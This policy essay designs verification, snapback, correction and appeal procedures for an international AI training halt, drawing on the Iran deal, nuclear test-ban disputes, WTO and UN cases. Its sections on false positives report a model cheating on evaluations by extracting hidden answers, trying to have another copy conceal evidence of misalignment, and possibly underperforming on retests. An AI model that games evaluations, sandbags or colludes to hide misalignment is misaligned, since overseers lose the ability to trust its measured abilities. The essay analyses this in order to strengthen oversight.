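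### From a complaint to restored sanctions

Drafters also wanted a way to bring sanctions back if Iran cheated. If any party thought another was breaking the deal, it could begin the following procedure:

1. A joint commission of all the parties has 15 days to resolve the complaint.
2. Foreign ministers then have another 15 days. At the same time, or instead, a three-member advisory board can give a non-binding opinion within 15 days.
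3. The commission has up to five days to consider that opinion.
4. If the complaining party is still not satisfied and regards the problem as "significant non-performance", it can notify the Security Council.
5. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it doesn't, the old sanctions return.

The procedure takes up to 65 days unless the parties extend one of the first two stages by consensus. The complaining party decides whether the answers satisfy it and whether the problem is significant, and no neutral body has to find that a breach occurred.

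The fifth step is the *snapback*, in which the UN Security Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no vote against from a permanent member, so one permanent member can end the relief by voting no, and any seven members can end it by withholding their votes. Normally, Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions on Iran, and any permanent member could have kept old ones in place by vetoing their removal (the reverse veto).

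The rule made relief easier to grant, because a government that feared Iranian cheating knew it could restore sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent. But it gave Iran only a weak guarantee that relief would last. It also set no smaller penalty for minor breaches, so a complaint about a small excess of uranium would restore every earlier UN sanction. Iran stated in the text that it might then stop carrying out the deal. Contracts signed before the sanctions returned had some protection, since the restored sanctions would not apply to them retroactively.

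### The American withdrawal

Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 without using the dispute procedure. The IAEA's verification reports from February and May that year (listed in United Nations, 2018) both found Iran within the deal's main limits. But Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms, so no inspection result could have met his main objections. The limits on enrichment would expire, and the deal did little about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

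Separating the roles therefore protected the fact-finding but did not guarantee that sanctions relief would last. A positive report had been enough to end UN sanctions in 2016, but later positive reports did not oblige the United States to keep its own sanctions lifted. After the United States reimposed them, Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

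In August 2020 the United States tried to use the snapback. In a legal argument circulated at the United Nations (2020), it argued that the Security Council resolution named it as a participant and gave it a fixed right to start the process, regardless of what it had since done about the deal. Most Council members disagreed, including Britain, France and Germany, and the Council took no action. The drafters could have avoided this dispute by adding one sentence on whether a country that leaves the deal keeps that right.

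### The snapback of 2025

Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. The procedure allowed 35 days before a complaint went to the UN Security Council, but the talks went on for years. Negotiators came close to reviving the deal in March 2022, but new Russian demands interrupted the talks. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

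The three European governments notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025. They acted then largely because their right to restore sanctions would expire on Termination Day, 18 October, and the process took 30 days, so they had to begin by mid-September. They offered to delay if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran's response did not satisfy them.

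On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

The resolution to continue sanctions relief fell five votes short, so no veto was needed to block it, but the default still decided the outcome. If the nine opponents had instead needed to pass new sanctions, they would have had exactly enough votes, but Russia or China would have vetoed the resolution.

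Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. Russia argued that the Europeans and the United States had lost the right to invoke the snapback by repeatedly breaking the deal. According to a paper circulated at the United Nations (2025) before the notification, a government also had to exhaust the dispute procedure first. The Europeans had a better case than the United States did in 2020, because they had never left the deal. But no court or panel could rule on whether the Europeans had met the conditions, so each side could act on its own reading.

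### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The snapback restored the sanctions without a vote, but enforcing them required further decisions that Russia and China could block. Although the Council's sanctions committee formally exists again, it still had no chair a year after the sanctions returned (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). The UN secretary-general proposed members for a panel of experts to monitor violations, but the Council never approved them. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, even though 11 of the 15 Council members supported it (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The United States now wants a separate multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*,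 2026).

Iran and Western governments disagree on whether the deal's UN resolution is still in force. In a letter of 2 December, quoted in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026), Iran insisted that the resolution had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the UN had no authority even to report on it. Western governments reply that the old sanctions returned three weeks before that date, so the scheduled expiry, known as Termination Day, never took effect.

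International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but they have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that they have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency can't rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material.

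At the IAEA board in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Russia, China and Iran answered that full inspections could resume only after hostilities ended and Iran had convincing guarantees against further attacks (statement quoted in Vestnik Kavkaza, *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*). The demand is more than a pretext, since war had broken out again in February, but it makes a technical check depend on a political settlement.

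### Weighing uranium and measuring models

The deal's first two stages would suit an AI halt. In the Heron example, each member country could pass its law in advance, permitting training once the technical agency reports that the release conditions are met. Governments would then have less chance to make new demands after a developer had done the work. They would also find it harder to stop a restart if a new danger appeared in the meantime, so the law should let them briefly suspend the restart if they identify that danger.

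The agency's report would be harder to write than the IAEA's, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, while uranium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present. Inspectors also know roughly how large their weighing errors are. In 2011 they found a possible discrepancy of several kilograms of natural uranium in Iran's records, and in 2014 they concluded that it was within the normal uncertainty of such measurements. Nobody can yet put a reliable margin of error on a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

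An AI agreement could still use the IAEA's method for things that inspectors can check directly, such as how many chips a data centre holds, whether a monitor runs on every training job, and whether a cluster is disconnected from the internet. The results would be harder to interpret, though. Negotiators can calculate from physics how much bomb material a given number of centrifuges can make in a year, but they have no comparable formula for working out how dangerous a given number of chips is. Any estimate would soon be out of date as training methods improved.

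The agency could therefore issue two reports. One would cover the countable conditions and take effect automatically, as the IAEA's did in 2016. The other would give the evaluators' judgment of whether the safeguards are good enough for a model like Heron, state how uncertain that judgment is, and go to the independent panel or to a vote. A single report that took effect automatically would be simpler, but it would put heavy pressure on the evaluators, because a disputed judgment could restart training in every member country.

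Inspectors need access to verify even conditions that can be counted. The IAEA's figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from before the bombing, and inspectors have not been able to verify it since. Software would be easier to move than uranium, so an AI inspectorate that lost access for a month could be less sure than nuclear inspectors of what had changed.

A snapback would help undo a mistaken restart if drafters set the voting thresholds carefully. Suppose the 40 members have lifted a halt, and one of them complains that a safeguard has failed. If the halt returns unless 30 members vote to continue training, any 11 can restore it by withholding their votes. If continuing takes only 21 votes, restoring the halt takes 20 members. The second rule better protects against a small group that never wanted the restart. An agreement should also require the technical agency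 to confirm the failure before the voting period starts, a step the Iran deal did not require.

Sixty-five days would be far too long for AI, since a model that escapes can do damage within days. The agency would need the power to pause a training run at once while members consider the complaint. It should also be able to stop only one developer or one type of training, because governments will hesitate to report a small failure if the only remedy is to halt everyone.

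The inspectorate should also stay in place after a halt ends, with its staff, budget and access rights secured for as long as members can restore the halt. In the Iran case, the old rules came back overnight, but two governments could stop the Council from appointing anyone to monitor compliance.

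## Correcting a finding that a model crossed the threshold

A developer whose model never crossed the threshold needs the finding reversed, so a restart procedure like the one in the Iran deal doesn't help. To get a reversal, the developer has to show what went wrong with the measurement. In the Heron example the mistake was easy to find, because anyone could recount the tokens. It would be much harder to find a mistake in several AI measurements published in 2026.

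### Where false positives come from

A score can depend on what the evaluators count as a success. In June METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put Sol's horizon at about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts raised it to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours.

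If a treaty had set its threshold at 24 hours, Sol would have been under it by the first method and over it by the other two, although the model and its work were the same. The 95% range was 5 to 40 hours with cheating counted as failure and 13 to 11,400 hours with it left out, so the margins of error would not have settled the matter. METR regarded none of the figures as robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. The right scoring rule also depends on what the threshold is for. If the threshold concerned hacking rather than ordinary software work, some of Sol's exploits would be good evidence that the model had crossed it.

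Statistical mistakes can also inflate a score. In March, METR (2026) removed a term from its calculation that had made its fitted curves too shallow, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A model reported at 24 hours could have dropped to about 19. Other reasonable choices matter more. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though that would have been a better performance. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task.

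The task lengths used in the test may also be wrong. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had used estimates for the rest. By its later analysis, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Researchers probably overestimated the length of the tasks rated longest, which would make the strongest models look stronger than they are. METR's rough correction would cut the time horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

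A model may also have seen the answers during training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a puzzle benchmark, describes the defence of reporting the best scores only on tasks that the organisers keep wholly or partly private. Leaks are hard to prove. When METR used only its private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. The drop suggests a leak, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of optimisation tasks, a type that the model also does well on elsewhere. METR suspects instead that its results are sensitive to a few tasks.

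Test set-ups cause some of the largest differences in scores. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines what the model can remember from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Both scores can be accurate, but an agreement that sets its threshold with one harness can produce a false positive if evaluators use the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports in September, including TNW's own, mixed the harnesses in this way by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol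 scored on the standard harness.

Finally, some findings are precautionary, meaning the evaluator reports only that it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company can reasonably manage its own product this way, but a precautionary finding is an awkward basis for a shared halt. The finding can be true even if the model is far below the threshold, so there may be no error to correct. The developer could get it reversed only by showing conclusively that the model had not crossed the threshold, which the evaluators could not do. An agreement should therefore label these findings provisional and keep them separate from measured ones.

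### What a second test can settle

Suppose that 5% of the models tested are truly over the threshold. The test detects 90% of those, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the models below. The chance that a flagged model is really over the threshold is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

The figure is low because so many of the models tested are below the line that false alarms outnumber correct detections by about two to one. If half of the models tested were over the line, the same positive result would mean a 90% chance that the model had crossed it.

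The table follows 10,000 tested models through a second test of the same quality. At the start, 500 of them are over the line.

| Result | Over the line | Below the line | Chance of being over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Two independent positives | 405 | 95 | 81% |
| A positive, then an independent negative | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| Two positives, when both tests share a flaw | 405 | 523 | 44% |
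| A positive, then a negative, when models may hide their ability | 248 | 855 | 22% |

A second positive is strong evidence if the two tests are independent. The fourth row assumes that half of the false alarms come from a flaw that both tests share, such as the same leaked questions. The models affected by that flaw test positive again, so a second positive raises the chance that a model crossed the threshold only to 44%. If every false alarm came from a shared flaw, a second positive would add no evidence. A new team that uses the first team's questions and harness will probably repeat its mistakes.

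A negative result from an independent retest cancels the first result and brings the chance that the model crossed the threshold back to 5%, but only if the retest was as likely as the first test to detect the ability. A weak set-up can hide an ability the model has. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once OpenAI stopped discarding the model's reasoning after each move and began condensing the record of old moves instead of cutting it off. OpenAI wanted to show that the official score was too low. A developer seeking a reversal would want a low score, and might prefer a set-up that discards its model's earlier reasoning and moves.

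The model may underperform on purpose. METR found that Sol showed substantial awareness of the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. Neither observation shows that Sol hid its abilities, but both make it harder to trust a low score. If models over the line hide their ability in half of all retests, as in the last row of the table, there is still a 22% chance that a model is over the line after a negative result. METR adds that a future model that misbehaves less may only have learned to avoid detection, and that evaluators can't check this without deep access to the developer's systems. A low retest should therefore count in full only if the retesters used a set-up at least as strong as the first team's and could inspect the model's reasoning.

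### The 150-kiloton dispute

For most of the 1980s, American officials said the Soviet Union had probably broken a nuclear treaty, and they based the accusation on a measurement with a known bias. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, barred both countries from testing a weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate did not approve ratification until 1990, but both governments observed the limit from 1976.

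The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves they produced. The method, as described in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, uses a relation of the form

$$m = a + b \log_{10} Y$$

where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. The American values of *a* and *b* were secret, but 0.75 will serve for *b* as an illustration. If waves from one test site arrive 0.35 magnitude units stronger than the formula assumes, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of

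$$10^{0.35/0.75} \approx 2.9$$

and a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 440.

There really was a bias of about this size. The Americans had derived their formula largely from explosions in Nevada, where hot rock beneath the test site absorbs much of the seismic energy. The cold, old rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The Office of Technology Assessment put the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 units. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the United States had a warning in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska.

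Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific review panel accepted that the estimates needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. With half of a 0.35 bias remaining, a 150-kiloton test would still look like one of about 260 kilotons. The panel's caution was a reasonable way to avoid missing a violation, but it made a false accusation more likely. The Air Force later increased the correction several times, yet from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

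The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that Soviet nuclear tests were consistent with compliance. About 10 of more than 200, depending on the method, had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many seemed to exceed it. A country that tests right at a limit will get some readings above it by chance, and an AI developer that trains right up to a threshold should expect the same.

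Officials treated uncertainty as evidence. In June 1988 testimony, the director of the US arms control agency called Soviet violations likely because the government could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. In effect, he presented a "cannot rule out" finding as one based on measurement.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, so that tests which looked like 300 kilotons became legal on paper. The Alaskan explosion is strong evidence against this, since it revealed the problem long before Carter took office. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* also confirmed a large bias by using waves that mostly bypass the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to allow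 for the differences between the sites. The physical evidence doesn't depend on who reported it, but the critics of the accusations were not all independent of one another, because van der Vink directed the congressional study and the seismologist Lynn Sykes, another critic, sat on its advisory panel.

Better averaging could not remove the bias. If each of *Z* independent methods is accurate to within a factor of *K*, their combined result is accurate to within

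$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. This reduces random scatter, but an error that all the methods share remains. To remove that, somebody had to measure an explosion of known size at the Soviet site. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification, and some senators opposed ratification because they doubted the measurements. The dispute therefore held up the evidence that could have settled it for about 12 years.

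In 1988 each country finally exploded a device near the limit and let the other measure it on site. The American method, which used a cable beside the explosion, measured the American test at around 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, the planned yield. American officials insisted that the test was clearly legal. They were probably right, but they were allowing for error in the measurement, which they had refused to do for the Soviet Union.

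Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, considers that the joint experiment finally resolved the issue. But the government corrected its finding grudgingly. In February 1990 its annual report to Congress dropped the word "likely" and stated only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet Dec 2024* (2017) credits the experiment with leading to ratification on 11 December 1990. Moscow had agreed to release the yields of the Soviet calibration tests, but the United States still refused to publish them, so outside scientists could not use them to check the formula.

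### The Kara Sea event

The same problem arose again on a smaller scale in 1997. On 16 August, seismic stations recorded a tremor near Russia's nuclear test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Russia had signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions the year before. Within about an hour, computers at an international data centre located the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 60 miles from the islands. Two days later, the CIA nevertheless warned policymakers that Russia had probably tested a weapon.

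*U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) explains how the mistake happened. Analysts were already suspicious because satellite photographs had shown crews lowering equipment into the ground at the test site. They discarded readings from two stations that they thought were poorly calibrated. Then somebody accidentally put the coordinates of an old nuclear test into the alert. Each step pushed the finding in the same direction, much as a flaw shared by repeated evaluations does.

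The United States complained to Moscow, and the accusation reached the newspapers in late August. Norwegian scientists had told the Pentagon on 21 August that they were confident the tremor was offshore. In early September the committee behind the alert accepted this in a classified report, but the government did not withdraw the public accusation. The data centre's director had planned to tell a scientific meeting that the tremor was most likely an earthquake, but his talk was cancelled because Defense Department officials objected. In mid-October a White House official still thought an explosion more likely than not. Sykes argues that once the allegation had passed up the chain of command, senior officials found it hard to admit it was false.

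The director of the CIA eventually asked four outside experts to review the evidence. On 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) stated that the tremor was almost certainly not nuclear, but that experts could not say for certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reported that many respected seismologists disagreed with the second point. One of the four reviewers, Eugene Herrin, had told Smith that it was an earthquake. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* argued that the panel's caution gave a misleading impression of what the monitoring system could do.

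The complaint is fair, but the hedge mattered less to Russia because the treaty bans only nuclear explosions, and the statement cleared Russia of one. An AI review panel likewise doesn't need to explain every odd result before it withdraws a finding, but it should explain its reasons for withdrawing it. *U.S. Formally Drops Claim Of Possible Nuclear Blast* (Smith, 1997) reported that the experts' report was classified. The National Security Archive published the report only years later.

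### A correction procedure

Both disputes lasted longer than the science required. An AI agreement could prevent this by fixing a timetable, which would start as soon as somebody with the right to do so asks for a review:

1. The board will already have sealed a copy of the exact model it tested, along with the questions, harness settings, answers and scoring code, on the day of the trigger finding.
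2. Within 10 days, a second team scores the records again under every reasonable rule. It looks for arithmetical mistakes, leaked questions and a harness that doesn't match the threshold.
3. Within 45 days, the same team tests the sealed model on new private questions, with a harness at least as strong as the first.
4. Within 60 days, a review panel that had no part in the original finding upholds it, withdraws it or declares it unproven, and publishes its reasons.

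The sealed records are easy to keep and may be enough to settle the case. METR could calculate three horizons for Sol because it had recorded which attempts involved cheating. If the board kept only the final score, the second team would have to start again, perhaps with a model that the developer had since changed.

The second team should also run its test on models whose abilities are well known, including some from each developer. This is equivalent to a calibration explosion. It would show, for instance, whether one company's models score high only because of how they split text. The agreement should require this calibration before any halt begins, so that a dispute can't delay it as the argument over ratification did.

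The developer should be able to protect trade secrets without being able to block a treaty panel's decision. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on Sol because OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any conclusions that depended on that information. METR warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. A treaty panel would need the right to publish its decision and enough of the evidence for other experts to test it.

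If the panel misses the 60-day deadline, the halt on the model should continue and the case should go to a higher body, as with a late restart decision.

The halt should also continue for that model during the review, since a mistaken restart could do far more harm than a two-month delay. Stopping every other developer at once is harder to justify. In the example above, a single positive result means only a 32% chance that even the tested model is above the threshold. The agreement could stop that model immediately and extend the halt to the rest of the industry after a second, independent positive, which raises the chance to 81%. Rivals might train an equally dangerous model in the meantime, so the board should be able to extend the halt sooner if the first score is far above the threshold.

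An unproven verdict is the hardest to handle, and precautionary findings will often end that way. If the halt ended automatically after one, evaluators would feel pressure to claim more certainty than they have, but if it continued automatically, a developer could wait for years over a doubt nobody can resolve. One compromise is to allow one more round of testing and then let the member governments vote on whether to accept the remaining doubt.

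If the panel withdraws the finding, it should name the fault, and the board should recheck every other model it judged with the same test. That includes the models it cleared, because a flaw that inflates one model's score may hide another model's ability.

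## Appeals and independent review

The developer may still think a trigger finding is wrong after a review panel upholds it, and another country may think the board was wrong to lift a halt. An appeal lets either take the dispute to a body that made neither decision. The Iran deal offered only an advisory board, whose opinions were not binding.

### Who may appeal, and to whom

*Standing* is the legal right to bring a challenge before a reviewing body. The EU's AI Act gives the developer the first chance to object. The Act places extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The developer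 bears the burden of proof, so the model stays in the category if the arguments are too weak.

The Commission can also designate a model itself. The developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and another six months after each refusal. Its request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. This rule suits a model whose risk has since fallen, but the Commission could refuse to treat Heron's miscounted tokens as a new reason because the error was there from the start.

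A developer with that kind of complaint would do better in court. Under the EU treaties, a company has two months to ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. Anyone else usually has to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which is hard for a citizen worried about AI. The Act partly makes up for this with a scientific panel whose alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model it has missed.

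The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining in the seabed beyond national waters, is one of the few international bodies that companies can sue. Article 187 of the Law of the Sea Convention lets the Authority's contractors take disputes to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. No contractor did so until June 2026, when Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining filed the Chamber's first two contested cases.

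NORI complained that the Authority had identified it as a possible rule-breaker without explaining why. A commission of experts had asked whether NORI was involved in any attempt to claim seabed resources outside the Convention's rules. The Chamber also heard from Nauru, the Pacific state that sponsors the company. According to ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Authority wanted the judges to withdraw Nauru's invitation to speak at that stage, but they refused and gave Nauru 30 minutes. States, unlike contractors, can also use the Convention's general dispute settlement system, according to Watson Farley & Williams, the law firm that represents NORI.

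An AI agreement could divide standing in a similar way. A developer could contest decisions about its own models, and its home government would be entitled to speak. Any member state could contest any decision, including one to lift a halt. Citizens and rival companies would have to persuade a government or a scientific panel to act for them. Some good complaints would go unheard, but if the tribunal were open to everyone, a company could delay a competitor's restart just by paying a lawyer to bring a case.

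### What an appeal may be about

Article 189 of the Convention limits what the seabed judges may decide. They can't review how the Authority uses its discretion, substitute their own discretion for it, or declare its rules invalid. They may rule on claims for damages and decide whether the Authority exceeded its jurisdiction, misused its power, or breached its obligations by applying a rule to one company. A drafting record published by the UN shows that the negotiators intended these limits.

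The Authority relied on Article 189 against NORI. It argued that questioning a contractor is discretionary, and that the complaint came too early because nobody had decided anything yet. The Chamber agreed that it could not judge whether NORI had broken the rules. But the Authority's own council had ordered "due process, transparency and fairness at every stage" of the inquiry, and the Chamber held that obeying this order was not discretionary. The ruling was provisional, so the Chamber could still find at the end of the case that it has no jurisdiction, or reject NORI's complaint.

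If an AI agreement had the same rule, Heron's developer could complain that the board had hidden its test records, but not that 0.70 was a foolish log-perplexity threshold. That seems right, since governments chose that number when they signed. The rule is less helpful when the developer accepts the threshold and the procedure but disputes the measurement.

### How far judges may weigh contested science

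The *standard of review* determines how far a reviewing body may replace the first decision-maker's judgment with its own. Judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) faced this question in a long dispute over beef. In 1998 they had ruled that a European ban on beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones lacked a proper risk assessment. The United States and Canada then put extra tariffs on European goods. In 2003 the Europeans adopted a new version of the ban, backed by new studies, and claimed to comply. Both countries disagreed and kept their tariffs.

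A WTO panel then heard from several scientists about oestradiol-17β, the hormone the Europeans had banned permanently, and found the European risk assessment inadequate. It relied on experts who thought any cancer risk from the meat was too small to calculate. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this finding in *United States* (2008) because the panel had, in effect, decided for itself which science was best. The panel should have identified the evidence behind the European assessment, checked that it came from "respected and qualified" sources, and asked whether the reasoning was objective and coherent. A government may rely on a minority scientific view that passes this test.

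Deference of this kind makes sense for judges who aren't scientists, and it lets governments choose how much risk to accept. But it protects whatever the first body decided. In the beef case that was a ban, so deference favoured caution. If an AI agency lifted a halt because a few respected researchers thought the monitor was good enough, the same test would protect the restart. A drafter could set a stricter test for decisions to lift a halt, for example by requiring the agency to explain why it rejected the majority view.

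How much deference is sensible also depends on the question. The table divides up the questions that might come up about Heron.

| Question | Who should have the last word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the board count tokens on the agreed scale? | The tribunal | Arithmetic has one right answer |
| Did the developer see the evidence and get a chance to reply? | The tribunal | Judges are experts in fair procedure |
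| Did the sabotage tests resemble real sabotage closely enough? | The technical agency, if its sources are qualified and its reasoning is coherent | Competent researchers can disagree |
| Is catching 95 of 100 planted acts enough? | The member governments | It is a choice about acceptable risk |

### Who has to go to court

The beef dispute also shows what can happen when each side waits for the other to sue. The WTO has a special procedure, under Article 21.5 of its dispute rules, for deciding whether a country has complied with a ruling, and it is supposed to take 90 days. The Europeans thought the Americans had to start it, since the Americans doubted that the new ban complied. The Americans disagreed. In November 2004 the Europeans instead filed a new complaint about the tariffs.

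The Appellate Body ruled in October 2008 that the tariffs had to end only once the Europeans had complied in substance, and that passing a new law in good faith was not enough. It also held that either side could start the special procedure, and it recommended that both do so without delay, as the USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* records. But after almost four years of litigation, it could not answer the main question, whether the new ban complied, because it had found so many faults in the panel's work. The two sides settled in 2009 with a deal that let more hormone-free beef into Europe.

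A developer that claims to have met a release condition could get stuck in the same way, because the halt continues during any delay and only the developer has a reason to hurry. The agreement should therefore let the developer go to the tribunal as soon as the agency rejects its evidence or misses the 30-day deadline borrowed from the FDA. The developer would still have to prove that it had met the condition, but the agency would have to give its reasons.

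### The UN Ombudsperson

Powerful governments may refuse to let judges overrule them on security. The United States, for example, has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention. A reviewer without a court's powers can still have great influence, as in the UN's sanctions against al-Qaida.

A committee of the Security Council's 15 members keeps a list of people whose assets every government must freeze. In October 2001 it added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. He had no right to see the evidence and nobody independent to appeal to. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the European regulation that froze his assets, because he had been given no chance to learn the case against him or answer it. European governments then could not keep enforcing UN sanctions that their own courts kept striking down.

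The Security Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests for removal from a sanctions list. Lang (2021) writes in *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law* that a court was "never in the cards". At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee, which still removed names by consensus. In 2010 the General Court annulled a second freeze on Kadi's assets and found that the new office did not amount to judicial review. The Council strengthened the office in June 2011.

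Since then, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all the members agree to keep them. Any member can also refer the case to the Security Council, and the sanctions stay in force until the Council decides. Previously, one government could keep a name on the list by withholding its agreement. It must now persuade every other member or take the case to the Council, where a permanent member could still use its veto. Kadi came off the list through the Ombudsperson process in October 2012.

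The UN Office of the Ombudsperson stated in 2024 that the committee had never overturned a recommendation. Of the first 100 cases to complete the process, 70 ended in removal, according to one of the Office's reports to the UN Security Council. A government's request for removal may be less likely to succeed than a request from the person concerned. If the government did not propose the original listing, the committee can grant its request only by consensus, according to Security Council guidance.

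The same default could work for a trigger finding. If the tribunal recommended reversal, the finding would lapse after 60 days unless 30 of the 40 members voted to keep it. Governments would keep the final say but would have to use it openly. However, the Ombudsperson's record comes from cases about individuals and small organisations, and a great power would care far more about a rival's AI model than about those cases.

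### Whether the halt continues meanwhile

The most common objection to appeals is that they would delay urgent halts. A developer could appeal on the day of the finding, keep training while the appeal was pending, and finish the model before anyone ruled.

An appeal lets training resume before a ruling only if filing it suspends the halt. In the EU, a court challenge leaves the Commission's decision in force unless the judges order otherwise. When Kadi won his case against an EU asset freeze in 2008, the Court of Justice still kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure before he could move his money.

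The earlier calculation of acceptable risk, which gave a limit of 1%, also favours keeping the halt during an appeal. With a wrongful restart still costing 99 and a year's needless delay 1, a 60-day appeal costs an innocent developer only about 0.16. If even a short period of training could bring on the full harm, the tribunal should suspend the halt only when

$$p < \frac{0.16}{0.16 + 99} \approx 0.2\%$$

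The limit moves back towards 1% if the danger builds up slowly over the year. Either way, a short appeal reduces what the developer loses by waiting and weakens its case for training during the appeal.

A second reply is that judges can act quickly. NORI filed on 5 June, the Chamber heard the case on 2 and 3 July, and it gave its interim order on 18 July, 43 days after the filing. NORI had wanted the judges to suspend the whole inquiry. They let it continue but ordered the Authority to follow due process in both the inquiry and its decision on extending NORI's contract. The Authority also had to give NORI the explanation of its questions and procedures that the company needed to defend itself, and a reasonable time to answer.

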